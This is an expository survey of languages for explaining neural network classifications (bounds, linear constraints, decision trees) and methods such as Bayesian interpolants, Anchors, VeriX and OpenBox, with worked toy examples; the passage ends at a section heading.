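# Bounds, linear constraints and decision trees as languages for explaining neural network decisions

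## What does it mean to explain a network's decision with a predicate?

A neural network is a function that turns a list of numbers into an output by passing them through layers of simple arithmetic units. The network is a classifier when its output is one of a few classes, such as the digits 0 to 9, a high or low risk of heart attack, or a yes or no on a loan. Anyone with access to the network can inspect every weight in it, but they can rarely work out from the weights why a particular applicant was refused a loan.

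One way to explain a network's decision is with a predicate, a statement that is either true or false of any given input. "Age ≥ 50 and cholesterol ≥ 240" is a predicate about patients. It explains the verdict "high risk" for one patient if it is true of that patient and if any patient it is true of is guaranteed, or at least very likely, to get the same verdict. How good the explanation can be depends heavily on the language in which the predicate is written. The simplest language limits one variable at a time, as in the example. A richer one can limit a weighted sum of several variables, so that a high age can make up for a low cholesterol level. Another option is a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to the input and branches on the results.

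### Class regions

A classifier gives every input exactly one class, so it divides the input space into regions, one for each class. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) write κ for the classifier and define the region of class c as the set of inputs x with κ(x) = c. The decision boundary is where regions meet. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute a weighted sum and output it if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into pieces and is linear on each one. Its decision boundary is therefore straight inside each piece and can bend only where pieces meet, as the plots in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application* (2019) show.

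A formula true of exactly the inputs in a region would tell the whole story of that class. Labbaf and colleagues call it a classification rule, and for a network of realistic size probably nobody would want to read one. They ask less of an explanation. A formula φ explains class c if, for every x in the input space,

φ(x) implies κ(x) = c.

Such a φ is a sufficient condition for the class. It covers part of the region, and other inputs in the region can belong to the class without satisfying φ.

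The running example is a network small enough to check by hand. Its two features, x₁ and x₂, each range over [0, 1]. It has one hidden unit, h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and outputs "yes" when h − 1 ≥ 0. Since neither feature can be negative, the ReLU leaves the sum unchanged, and the output is "yes" exactly when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. The input space is a square, the boundary is its diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the "yes" region is the triangle above that diagonal. The decision to explain is the "yes" at (0.8, 0.7), where the sum is 1.5. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022), a survey of explanation methods with formal guarantees, uses a similar network with two binary inputs, which computes a logical "or". Here the features are continuous, so the boundary is a sloped line, and the choice of language matters because of that slope.

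### Vocabulary, atoms and connectives

An explanation language is defined by three choices. The first is its vocabulary, the set of variables that a statement may mention. These can be input features, hidden units, or named concepts such as "has stripes" that some part of the system computes. *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences* (McMillan, 2020) makes the vocabulary an explicit parameter, which the user sets by picking quantities in the network. In the paper's example, a network reads a handwritten digit as a "7", and the explanation is that one unit in the second layer has an activation of at most 0.2 and another has an activation of at least 3.5.

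Atoms are the smallest statements of the language, those with no "and", "or" or "if" inside. A bound is an atom that compares one variable with a constant, such as x₁ ≥ 0.5. A linear constraint is an atom that compares a weighted sum of variables with a constant:

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≥ b.

A linear constraint with only one nonzero weight is a bound, so a language with linear constraints can also express bounds. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026), which presents a tool for querying decision trees, gives an everyday example. Water in a cup is liquid when 0 < T₁ + T₂ < 100, where T₁ is the room temperature in Celsius and T₂ is what a heater adds. Neither T₁ nor T₂ alone determines whether the water is liquid. But if T₁ is fixed at −10, the condition reduces to a pair of bounds on T₂, 10 < T₂ < 110.

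Whether a statement counts as a bound also depends on the vocabulary. In the two-input network, exactly the same inputs satisfy h ≥ 1, which is a bound on the hidden unit, and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, which is a linear constraint on the features.

Connectives join atoms into longer statements. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, da Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) separates the two in a formal grammar, where the atoms are linear inequalities and the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "implies" build everything else. Most explanations use far less of this grammar. A conjunction, for example, joins its atoms only with "and". *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza and colleagues, 2023) uses conjunctions of ranges, with one range for each feature the explanation needs. Rocha Filho and colleagues prefer ranges to single values because a finding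 that applies to patients between 175 and 185 cm tall and between 50 and 60 years old is more informative than one about a height of 180 cm and an age of 56.

A decision tree combines atoms by branching. Each internal node holds a test, each answer leads to another node, and every path ends at a leaf with a class. Every input follows exactly one path, so a tree gives an answer for every input, unlike a single conjunction. The tests are usually bounds. A tree that tests linear constraints on several features is called oblique. A path is equivalent to the conjunction of its tests, and the tree's full condition for a class is the disjunction ("or") of all the paths that end in that class. State and colleagues use this relationship between trees and conjunctions in their tool.

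A linear constraint describes a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat surface. For a bound, that surface is perpendicular to one of the axes. A conjunction describes the intersection of its half-spaces, which is a box with sides parallel to the axes if the constraints are all bounds, and more generally a polytope, whose faces can tilt in any direction. An unbounded region is strictly a polyhedron rather than a polytope, but finite feature ranges ensure that the region is bounded. A decision tree partitions the space into boxes, or into polytopes if the tree is oblique, and assigns a class to each.

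Here is the "yes" at (0.8, 0.7) in each language, with the features as vocabulary:

- As a conjunction of bounds: x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ ≥ 0.5.
- As a linear constraint: x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.
- As a decision tree: test whether x₁ ≥ 0.5. If so, answer "yes" when x₂ ≥ 0.25 and "no" otherwise. If not, answer "yes" when x₂ ≥ 0.75 and "no" otherwise.

### Guarantees and frequencies

The conjunction is a sufficient condition because a counterexample would need x₁ ≥ 0.5, x₂ ≥ 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ < 1 all at once, but adding the two bounds gives x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Labbaf and colleagues use a solver to prove sufficiency for real networks. They write the network, the permitted feature ranges, the candidate explanation and the claim "the class is not c" as one formula, and the solver shows that no input satisfies it. This is feasible because linear relations joined by "and" and "or" can express what a ReLU network computes (for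 a unit with weighted sum z, either z ≥ 0 and the output is z, or z < 0 and the output is 0). *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) uses the same kind of translation to measure how far an input can move before its class changes.

The tree fails this test. Its path for (0.8, 0.7) is x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ ≥ 0.25, and the point (0.6, 0.3) satisfies both bounds although the network's output there is "no". The path is still right for most inputs that satisfy it, which may be enough for many purposes. McMillan bases his whole account on this weaker relation, replacing implications with conditional probabilities. If I is the explanation and B is the event that the network gives the output in question, precision is P(B | I), the share of inputs satisfying the explanation that receive the explained output. Recall is P(I | B), the share of inputs with that output that satisfy the explanation.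 In practice, both are frequencies in a data set.

If the inputs of the toy network spread evenly over the square, areas give the values directly:

| Explanation of "yes" | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ ≥ 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ ≥ 0.25 (the tree's path) | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the bound x₂ ≥ 0.5 to the single bound x₁ ≥ 0.5 raises precision and lowers recall. Low recall is acceptable because an explanation only has to account for one decision, and other "yes" inputs can have their own explanations.

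Precision and recall depend on the data. If the two features are always equal in practice, x₁ ≥ 0.5 alone has precision 1 and recall 1, even though the network adds both features with equal weight. McMillan acknowledges that his explanations are statistical, not causal, and that their variables might be merely correlated with the output. A proven sufficient condition has precision 1 on any data where at least one input satisfies it. But the proof has to cover every point in the input space, including points like (0.9, 0) that never occur when the features are equal, and this can make the explanation narrower than necessary. Marques-Silva lists work on input constraints, which exclude impossible inputs from the proof, among the newer topics in the field.

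A reader can't tell a proven explanation from an unproven one by looking. Anchors, a popular method that searches for rules by sampling, can produce a rule such as "if sepal width ≤ 3.0 and petal length > 1.5, then versicolor" for an iris flower, an example from Rocha Filho and colleagues. The rule looks like a guarantee, but it hasn't been proven. Marques-Silva mentions an unproven explanation that was consistent with both a declined bank loan and an approved one. This defect is serious if the applicant takes the rule as a guarantee, though an accurate precision figure alongside the rule would make it tolerable.

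A tree that imitates a network is a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the original. Surrogates are usually measured by fidelity, which is how often they give the same output as the network. The tree above agrees with the toy network on 7/8 of the square. They disagree in four small triangles along the diagonal, where the tree's right-angled steps don't follow the slope. Fidelity averages over all inputs and classes, so it can be high even when a particular path matches the network poorly. State and colleagues therefore also report fidelity for each leaf, as the estimated probability that the network agrees with the tree on inputs that reach that leaf, which is the precision of the path.

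Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one input and must be true of it, while a global one concerns a class or the whole classifier. In Marques-Silva's terms, a local problem consists of a classifier, a point and its class, and a global problem leaves out the point. The conjunction x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ ≥ 0.5 is a local explanation of the decision at (0.8, 0.7), but it is false at (0.9, 0.2), so it cannot explain the decision there, even though the output is also "yes". The complete tree is a global surrogate, and the path that (0.8, 0.7) takes through it is a local explanation. A surrogate can also be local if it is fitted only to the network's behaviour near the input being explained.

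### The choice of language

McMillan wrote his explanations as conjunctions of bounds. He called these a natural choice because they are easy to compute and understand, and because they allow higher precision in exchange for lower recall. He named two alternatives: using other atoms, such as linear constraints, or generalising conjunctions to, for example, decision trees. The two can be combined in a decision tree that tests linear constraints, called an oblique tree.

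Timing a computation can show whether an explanation is easy to compute, but whether it is easy to understand depends on people. Understandability here means how correctly and quickly people can use an explanation for a stated task, such as predicting what the network will do with a new input. A conjunction of two bounds certainly looks easier to understand than a weighted sum of five variables, but that appearance is weak evidence. McMillan's experiments measured precision, recall and the number of atoms, and did not test the explanations on readers.

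He is typical of the field in this respect. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large publication database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with phrases that suggest an evaluation by people, and 128 of these, or 0.7 percent of the total, had carried one out. The true share is surely higher, since a paper can report a user study without using one of the search phrases in its abstract. But an earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues, of 300 papers from leading conferences, found that only one in five had tested with users. Suh and colleagues also found that papers without a human evaluation often treated it as obvious that a concise explanation is a clear one. Many of the evaluations they did find amounted to asking people whether they thought the method was explainable,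 yes or no, which someone can answer without being able to apply the explanation to a new case.

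## What can a short conjunction of bounds say, and how is one found?

A conjunction of bounds describes a box, so explaining a decision with one means finding a box that contains the input and as few inputs of other classes as possible. One can check a candidate box either by counting how often the network gives inputs inside it the same class as the original input, or by proving that it always does. Counting takes much less computation, and McMillan uses only counting.

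### Bayesian interpolants

McMillan's method adapts Craig interpolation from automated reasoning. When a statement A implies a statement B, a Craig interpolant is a statement I such that A implies I, I implies B, and I mentions only variables that A and B share. Verification tools use interpolants to generalize from a fact about one case, such as a single path through a program, to a fact about many cases.

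For a network, A is "the input is x" and B is "the output is class c". Conditional probabilities take the place of the implications, and the chosen vocabulary takes the place of the common variables. A Bayesian interpolant has to meet three conditions:

P(I | A) ≥ α

P(B | I) ≥ α

P(I | B) ≥ γ

The condition on P(I | A) ties the explanation to the input. If A describes one exact image, P(I | A) is 1 when I is true of that image and 0 otherwise, so the condition requires I to be true of it. The parameter α, for example 0.98, is also the target for precision, P(B | I), and γ is the minimum recall, P(I | B). The data set used to calculate the frequencies must include x.

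The search begins with single bounds. Any constant could bound a variable v, but McMillan uses fractiles to choose only two candidates per variable. The lower fractile of a group of examples at level p is the greatest c for which at least a share p of the group has v ≥ c. The upper fractile is the least c for which at least a share p has v ≤ c. Sorting the examples by v gives both fractiles.

The candidate lower bound is v ≥ c, where c is the smaller of the lower fractile of A at level α and the lower fractile of B at level γ. Taking the smaller one ensures that the bound holds for x and for at least a share γ of the class. The candidate upper bound is built the same way, using the larger of the two upper fractiles. Both candidates are as tight as these conditions allow, because tighter bounds usually, though not always, have higher precision. The procedure computes both candidates for every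 variable and keeps the bound with the highest precision.

McMillan's small example has one variable, with α = 0.95 and γ = 0.75. The input has v = 6, so both fractiles of A are 6. For class B, the lower fractile is 4 and the upper is 5. The candidates are v ≥ min(6, 4) = 4, with precision 3/4, and v ≤ max(6, 5) = 6, with precision 4/5, so the procedure returns v ≤ 6. Its precision is well short of 0.95, and McMillan expects a single bound to fall short in most cases.

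The procedure adds bounds to the conjunction one at a time. After each addition, it discards every example that fails the conjunction so far, which directs the search at the remaining errors. It then multiplies γ by a factor μ below 1 and looks for the best bound on the remaining examples. It stops when precision reaches α or the conjunction reaches a maximum length.

A second example has two variables and a class of six members, with γ = 0.8 and μ = 0.9. The first bound holds for five members and for two examples outside the class, so precision is 5/7 and recall is 5/6. Adding another bound excludes those two outside examples and one member. Four members remain, so precision is 1 and recall is 4/6, and the search ends.

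### Results on handwritten digits

McMillan tried this on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, with a network that classified 98.2 percent of the test images correctly. The explanations could use bounds on any of the 4,732 units in a hidden layer, each of which depends on a patch of 4 × 4 pixels. For ten images that the network classified as a seven, the explanations had 3.2 bounds on average, with precision 0.982 and recall 0.123.

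That recall mostly reflects the settings, γ = 0.55 and μ = 0.9. Each new bound must keep at least a fraction γ of the class members that the earlier bounds kept, and γ is multiplied by μ after each step. Three bounds therefore guarantee a recall of only 0.55 × 0.495 × 0.446, or about 0.12, on the data used for the search. The precision is more impressive, because three units out of thousands are enough to predict the output 98 percent of the time. McMillan takes this as a sign that the network's internal representation is highly redundant.

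Bounds on hidden units are hard to interpret, so he applied the method again to each one, searching for a conjunction of bounds on the 16 pixels that feed the unit. He then joined these conjunctions into a list of pixels that must be bright and pixels that must be dark. For a seven, the bright pixels tend to mark the upper right corner, and the dark ones lie above and to the left of the strokes. The explanations used 12.4 of the 784 pixels on average over thirty images, ten each that the network classified as a seven, a five and a three. Computing the explanations for both layers took 2.8 seconds per image.

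McMillan then computed pixel explanations for 1,000 images, 100 for each digit, and tested them on 40,000 others that he had kept out of the search, though the network had trained on them. He had estimated that chaining several approximate steps would reduce precision to about 0.92, but he measured 0.996. He attributes this to the search learning the conditions for each patch separately, so that a conjunction of them is true only where several fairly reliable signs agree. Such agreement is rare, and average recall was 0.005. Of the explanations, 51 percent were true of none of the 40,000 images, so the precision figure comes from the other 49 percent.

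An explanation of one decision doesn't need high recall, but recall this low is a problem. A conjunction that fixes all 784 pixels at their values in x has precision 1 for any image x and any network, because it is true only of x, and it explains nothing. An explanation with a dozen pixels is less trivial. But if it is true of no other image in a large collection, the data contain no evidence that those pixels would lead to the same output for other images.

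To be 95 percent confident that an explanation has precision of at least 0.98, one needs about 150 fresh images that satisfy it, with no errors among them. Each digit accounts for roughly 4,000 of the 40,000 images, so a recall of 0.005 supplies only about 20. The 0.996 figure pools hundreds of explanations, so it is good evidence about the method as a whole but much weaker evidence about any single explanation. At the hidden layer, McMillan also found that lowering γ slightly reduced precision on new images because the search was fitting its bounds to too few examples, which is why he sets a minimum recall.

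### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) also counts examples, but generates its own around the input. An anchor is a conjunction that is true of x and nearly always keeps the model's output the same while the rest of the input varies. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any classifier. The atoms are typically bounds in tables of numbers. In text they require certain words to be present, and in images they fix whole segments.

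*MAnchors* (2025), which speeds the method up by reusing earlier rules, summarises the search as follows:

1. List the atoms that are true of x, and start with an empty rule.
2. Extend the rule with each unused atom in turn, which gives a set of candidates.
3. Generate altered copies of x, run the model on them, and estimate each candidate's precision and coverage. Coverage is the share of inputs that satisfy the rule, whatever their class.
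4. If any candidate reaches the precision threshold, return the one with the greatest coverage. Otherwise keep the most precise candidate and go back to step 2.

The precision estimates come from samples, so they have some error. To account for this, Anchors uses the KL-LUCB algorithm, which keeps a confidence interval around each candidate's precision and draws more samples where the intervals leave the ranking uncertain. A rule passes only if the lower end of its interval is high enough. *A Sea of Words* (2022), a mathematical analysis of Anchors on text, gives the usual threshold as 0.95. It also notes that the default implementation keeps several promising rules at each step and selects the shortest rule rather than the one with the greatest coverage, because coverage takes a lot of computation and shorter rules tend to cover more.

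The guarantee is therefore that, with high confidence, at least 95 percent of samples keep their class, but only for one particular way of generating samples. In the running example, the network answers "yes" when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, and the input is (0.8, 0.7). If the samples spread evenly over the square, the bound x₁ ≥ 0.5 has precision 0.75 and needs at least one more bound to reach 95 percent. If the samples stay within 0.3 of the input in each coordinate, more than 98 percent of them are "yes", so even the empty rule passes.

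In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) tested whether anchors still preserve the network's predicted class under further sampling. They computed anchors for 100 MNIST digits and 100 traffic signs, then repeatedly replaced everything outside each anchor with parts of other images. After 10 replacements, 85 of the MNIST anchors had kept the class every time. After 1,000 replacements, only 37 of the MNIST anchors and 15 of the traffic sign anchors had done so.

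They present this as a weakness of Anchors, but many of the MNIST anchors must have been far more precise than the 0.95 threshold requires. A rule with precision of exactly 0.95 has less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 100 independent trials, and 52 of the anchors did. The test does show how far 95 percent precision is from a guarantee, which matters if someone is looking for exceptions. For everyday prediction, 95 percent may be enough. In the user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people predicted a model's behaviour more precisely with anchors than with linear explanations.

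### Abductive and inflated explanations

Getting a guarantee requires a proof. An abductive explanation is a set S of features that is sufficient for the class when each has its value from the input v:

for every x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = c.

The set must also be minimal, meaning that dropping any feature breaks the guarantee. As a box, it has zero width in the features it fixes and full width in the others. Marques-Silva traces the recent work on such explanations to two independent research teams, whose first results raised doubts about whether the approach would ever be practical. The networks in those early experiments were tiny. Wu and colleagues mention one with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 units that distinguished between two digits.

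The standard algorithm, as *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes it, removes features from the explanation one at a time. It starts with every feature fixed and uses a solver to check, for each feature in turn, whether letting it take any value in its range could change the class. If so, the feature stays in the explanation; otherwise, the algorithm frees it permanently. One pass is enough because freeing more features can only make it easier for the class to change, so a feature that had to stay would still have to stay if it were checked again later.

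In the running example, if x₁ is free, it can fall to 0, which lowers the sum to 0.7 and changes the answer to "no". If x₂ is free, the sum can fall to 0.8, which is also a "no". Both features have to stay, so the explanation is x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.7. This explanation is proven correct, but it only restates the input.

Inflated explanations were designed to fix this. In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza and colleagues present an algorithm that widens each value in an abductive explanation to an interval. For each numerical feature, it first tries to prove that the class stays the same when the upper bound is the top of the feature's range. If it can't, it raises the upper bound from the original value in steps of size δ until the proof fails, then goes back one step. It then lowers the lower bound in the same way. A binary search can replace the small steps. For a feature with unordered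 values, such as the colour of a car, the algorithm tries to add the other values one by one.

Their example is a formula for student grades. The score is the larger of 0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H and R, where Q, X and H are marks for a quiz, an exam and homework, and R is the mark for an optional project, all out of 10. A score of at least 7 and below 9 earns a B. A student with Q = 5, X = 10, H = 5 and R = 8 gets a B, and the abductive explanation is Q = 5 and R = 8. With steps of 0.2, Q can rise to 6.6, since full marks for the exam and homework then give 8.98, which is still below 9. Q can fall to 0, since R = 8 is enough for a B. R can range from 7 to 8.8. The inflated explanation is "Q between 0 and 6.6, and R between 7 and 8.8", which a student could use.

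*Delivering Inflated Explanations* tests its algorithm on random forests, which are collections of decision trees, and not on neural networks. Across 38 data sets, the algorithm took about 7 seconds on average and widened the explanations on all but three.

### The order of relaxation

Inflating the running example shows a problem that affects every method that relaxes features one at a time. Both features can rise to 1, but their sum starts at 1.5 and must stay at 1 or above, so they can fall by only 0.5 in total. Whichever feature is relaxed first falls by the full 0.5, which leaves the other no room to fall.

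| Order | Explanation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | x₁ ≥ 0.3 and x₂ ≥ 0.7 | 1 | 0.42 |
| x₂ first | x₁ ≥ 0.8 and x₂ ≥ 0.2 | 1 | 0.32 |
| both together, in equal steps | x₁ ≥ 0.55 and x₂ ≥ 0.45 | 1 | 0.495 |

All three boxes are correct, and none of them can be enlarged. But a reader who saw only x₁ ≥ 0.8 and x₂ ≥ 0.2 might well conclude that the network gives x₁ more weight, when it weighs the two features equally. The student grades example avoids this problem because its formula takes a maximum, so widening the interval for Q or R doesn't limit how far the other can widen, and the intervals are the same in either order.

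The order in which features are checked can also determine which ones appear in the explanation, as in VeriX, the method of Wu and colleagues. Requiring the class to stay the same whatever value a pixel takes is often too strict for an image classifier, so VeriX lets features vary only within a distance ε of their original values. It goes through the features one by one and uses a neural network verifier, a program that proves or refutes statements about a network, to check whether the class can change when the current feature and those already found irrelevant vary by up to ε. If the verifier proves that it can't, the current feature counts as irrelevant. Otherwise, VeriX adds the feature to the explanation, along with the counterexample that the verifier found.

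With ε = 0.3 on the running example, varying x₁ alone leaves the sum at 1.2 or more, so x₁ is irrelevant. Varying x₂ as well could bring the sum down to 0.9, so the explanation is x₂ = 0.7. Testing the features in the opposite order gives x₁ = 0.8 instead. The explanation depends just as much on ε. With ε = 0.2 it is empty, because no change within that distance can alter the class, and with ε = 0.6 it contains both features.

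Wu and colleagues call these explanations optimal, meaning that no feature can be removed from the set. A different set could still have fewer features. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), which deals with networks that add up a separate function of each feature, distinguishes subset-minimal explanations from cardinally minimal ones, which have the fewest features possible. Suppose the class has a margin of 0.5 over the other classes, and varying three features can use up 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 of it. Freeing the 0.5 feature first exhausts the margin and leaves two features in the explanation, while freeing the two 0.25 features first leaves only one.

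This is roughly the reasoning behind VeriX's ordering rule, which ranks features by how much the network's confidence changes when each is altered alone, and frees the least sensitive first. On MNIST, with ε at 5 percent, this gave explanations of 180.6 pixels on average, against 294.2 for a random order. But when De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) compared several orders with the same verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, VeriX's order left 737 pixels in the explanation on a small network that classifies traffic signs, while an order based on the verifier's estimate of the margin left 352. The network, the images and the strength of the guarantee were identical, so a long explanation may be due more to the search than to the network.

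These pixel counts understate the size of VeriX's explanations relative to McMillan's 12.4, because McMillan's explanations place no condition on the other pixels. A VeriX explanation of 180 MNIST pixels fixes those at exact values and confines the remaining 600 or so to within ε of their original values. It therefore bounds every pixel, and it almost certainly holds for no other image in the collection. The proof guarantees its precision, but the objection to explanations with tiny recall still applies fully.

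### Cheaper proofs and larger networks

VeriX needs one verifier query for each feature, and the worst-case time for a query grows exponentially with the size of the network. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, VeriX took about three minutes to explain an MNIST digit and 14 minutes to explain a traffic sign, while Anchors took under half a minute. Much of the work since then has been on making queries faster or using fewer of them.

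Boxes help here because arithmetic on them is easy, which is partly why Adam and Likas (2023) chose them in *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance*. They use interval analysis, a branch of mathematics that replaces each number in a calculation with a range. If x₁ and x₂ both lie in [0.5, 1], their sum lies in [1, 2], so the toy network's output h − 1 lies in [0, 1]. A few additions and subtractions thus prove that the answer is always "yes". But the ranges can come out too wide. If x lies in [0, 1], interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−1, 1], although it is always 0. Something similar happens in a network, where each input feeds many units whose outputs are later combined, so the method fails to prove some things that are true.

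If the method can't prove that a feature is unnecessary, it keeps that feature, so a failed proof makes the explanation longer but not wrong. Wu and colleagues measured this effect by replacing their exact verifier with one that only propagates bounds through the network. On MNIST, computing time fell by about 40 percent, and explanations grew from 180.6 to 330.8 pixels.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) aims for both speed and short explanations. It replaces the network with a smaller, abstract one whose output ranges enclose the original outputs, so any explanation that is sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. If the explanation isn't minimal for the original network, the method refines the abstraction and continues. *FAME* (2026) also uses enclosing bounds, but frees features in batches. It picks each batch by solving a knapsack problem, which means packing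 items into a limited space. In the toy network, the space would be the margin of 0.5, and with ε = 0.3 only one of the two features would fit.

VeriX+, which *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced as a successor to VeriX, also groups features. It tests many features at once and splits the group in half when the proof fails. De Palma and colleagues found that this saves time when explanations are short and most groups pass. On large networks, where explanations are long, it was usually slower than testing features one by one. Their algorithm, FaVeX, switches between the two approaches and looks for new counterexamples close to old ones. On small networks, it was up to 16 times faster than the halving method.

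Another problem is that the verifier often runs out of time on large networks. When this happens, VeriX adds the feature being checked to the explanation, although it may be irrelevant. De Palma and colleagues instead sort features into three groups: those the verifier has proved irrelevant, those for which it has found a counterexample, and those it could not decide. Undecided features stay free to vary in later queries, which enlarges the region being examined and makes counterexamples easier to find.

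They tested this on a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, far more than in the early experiments. For MNIST digits with ε = 0.25, the older definition took four hours per image and returned 452 of the 784 pixels, with no counterexamples. The new one took 74 minutes and returned 457 pixels, of which 207 had a counterexample and 249 were undecided, meaning that nobody knows whether they matter. These are averages over only three images. The new definition is faster, but its list is still long, covering more than half the image. De Palma and colleagues concede that the standard explanation is too large to be meaningful, and argue that the pixels with counterexamples are the informative part.

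*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses information between successive queries, since they differ only in which features are fixed. When a query ends in a counterexample or a timeout, the queries that follow from it inherit the verifier's learned conflicts, which are combinations of unit states it has already ruled out. De Palma and colleagues had tried a related form of reuse, which gave a speedup of about 1.7 times on their small networks and none on the large ones. The benefit may therefore depend heavily on network size.

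Most of this newer work fixes features at single values, but Labbaf and colleagues computed true intervals for neural networks, including one that predicts the risk of a heart attack. They used the verifier Marabou and strictly limited the number of attempts to widen each feature. When they plotted the boxes for two features at a time, many were rectangles, but others were a line or a single point because one or both features hadn't widened at all. A box has to stop growing as soon as one of its corners touches the decision boundary, even if the rest of the box is far from it. In the running example, every box stops at the diagonal this way, and the best one covers only half of the "yes" region.

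## What do linear constraints add, and what do they cost?

A linear constraint can state a trade-off between features, which a conjunction of bounds can't do because each bound applies regardless of the other features' values. In the running example, the single constraint x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 covers the whole "yes" region, while the best box covers only half of it. The example favors linear constraints because its decision boundary is one straight line. Larger networks have boundaries with many bends, and an explanation may need a separate constraint for each flat part.

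### The linear pieces of a network

Linear constraints also match the way a ReLU network works, since the network is linear on each of many polytopes. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, use this fact to explain decisions without any search. Their method, OpenBox, counts a ReLU as on when its weighted sum is positive and as off otherwise. For an input x, it has three steps:

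1. Run the network on x and record which ReLUs are on.
2. Replace each ReLU that is on with its weighted sum, and each one that is off with 0. Every layer is now linear, and multiplying the layers together gives the class scores as one linear function of the features, Wx + b.
3. Write the weighted sum of each hidden unit as a linear function of the features in the same way, and add the inequality that keeps the unit in its recorded state (sum > 0 for on, sum ≤ 0 for off).

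The inequalities from step 3 define a polytope around x, and the function from step 2 gives the network's exact scores everywhere inside it. Computing both takes a few matrix multiplications and no verifier queries.

A small network from Labbaf and colleagues is convenient for following the steps. It has three features, each between 0 and 4, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

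The output is class 1 when h₁ ≥ 4h₂, and class 2 otherwise. At the input (1, 1, 3), the weighted sums are 5 and −3, so the first unit is on and the second is off. The polytope is therefore 2x₁ + x₃ > 0 and x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃. Inside it, h₂ is 0, so the condition for class 1 becomes 2x₁ + x₃ ≥ 0, which the first inequality already guarantees. That inequality holds almost everywhere, which leaves x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃ as the explanation.

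Class 1 extends beyond this polytope. When the second unit is on, the condition for class 1 is 2x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4(x₂ − x₁ − x₃), which simplifies to 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂. This inequality also holds wherever the second unit is off, so it describes the whole class region. If inputs are spread evenly over the cube, the OpenBox explanation has a recall of 0.91. Relaxing x₂ first, then x₁, then x₃ gives the box x₁ ≥ 1/6 and x₃ ≥ 3, which has a recall of only 0.26.

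The polytope alone determines the class here, but it doesn't always. Chu and colleagues trained one of their networks to tell ankle boots from bags in small greyscale images. Of the 8,000 training images, 3,991 boots and 3,997 bags lay in the same polytope, so knowing that an image is in that polytope doesn't help predict its class. A sufficient condition must also include the inequalities that make the explained class's score the highest. The result is a conjunction with one inequality for each ReLU and one for each rival class, and its precision is 1.

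A network with N ReLUs has 2ᴺ conceivable on-off patterns, but the training data reached far fewer. The data reached 78 of 1,024 in an ordinary ten-ReLU network for boots and bags, and 266 of about four million in a network with 22 ReLUs and two input features. These networks are tiny, though, and *SyReNN* notes that the number of polytopes over the whole input space can be exponential. Its tool computes the polytopes exactly but is designed for low-dimensional slices of the space, such as a plane.

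Many of these polytopes may not affect the class. Snyder and Vishwanath (2019), in *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits*, prove that any ReLU network with a yes-or-no output is equivalent to a set of linear constraints joined by "and" and "or". They trained a nine-layer network with about 700,000 parameters on data with two features, and found that its output was "yes" exactly when at least one of six linear constraints held. Their plots suggest that so few were enough because the lines along which hidden units switch on or off mostly ran parallel to the decision boundary, which can bend only where it crosses one of them. This is encouraging for linear constraints as a language, but data with two features is an easy case, and the equivalent formulas for MNIST were more complicated.

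### Local weights

Linear explanations often come as a list of weights without a constraint. LIME, an earlier method from the same researchers as Anchors, makes altered copies of the input, runs the network on them, fits a linear model to the outputs and reports its weights. In the running example, a perfect fit to the network's score would give x₁ and x₂ a weight of 1 each. These weights correctly show that the two features matter equally.

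But a list of weights is not a predicate, because it is neither true nor false of an input. The weights are the same at (0.9, 0.9), where the answer is "yes", and at (0.1, 0.1), where it is "no". Turning them into a linear constraint requires a constant, here 1, and showing that the constraint is a sufficient condition requires a proof. OpenBox's weights, W, are not a predicate on their own either, and Chu and colleagues keep only W when they display the weights as images. OpenBox can yield a sufficient condition because it also supplies b and the polytope, and both are exact.

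Chu and colleagues compared LIME and OpenBox on 600 test images from each of two clothing data sets. LIME's linear models didn't quite reproduce the network's predictions for boots and bags, and they were far off for coats and pullovers, which are harder to tell apart. The network outputs probabilities, but some of LIME's outputs fell outside the range from 0 to 1. OpenBox is guaranteed to match the network, and it did so on every image.

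They also compared the weights for each image with those for its nearest neighbour. OpenBox gave both images identical weights in about half of the pairs, and LIME's weights were much less similar. This test probably favours OpenBox, because a network with ten ReLUs has few polytopes and neighbouring images often share one. In a larger network, a small change to the image is more likely to switch a ReLU on or off and so change the weights.

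### Explanations from proofs

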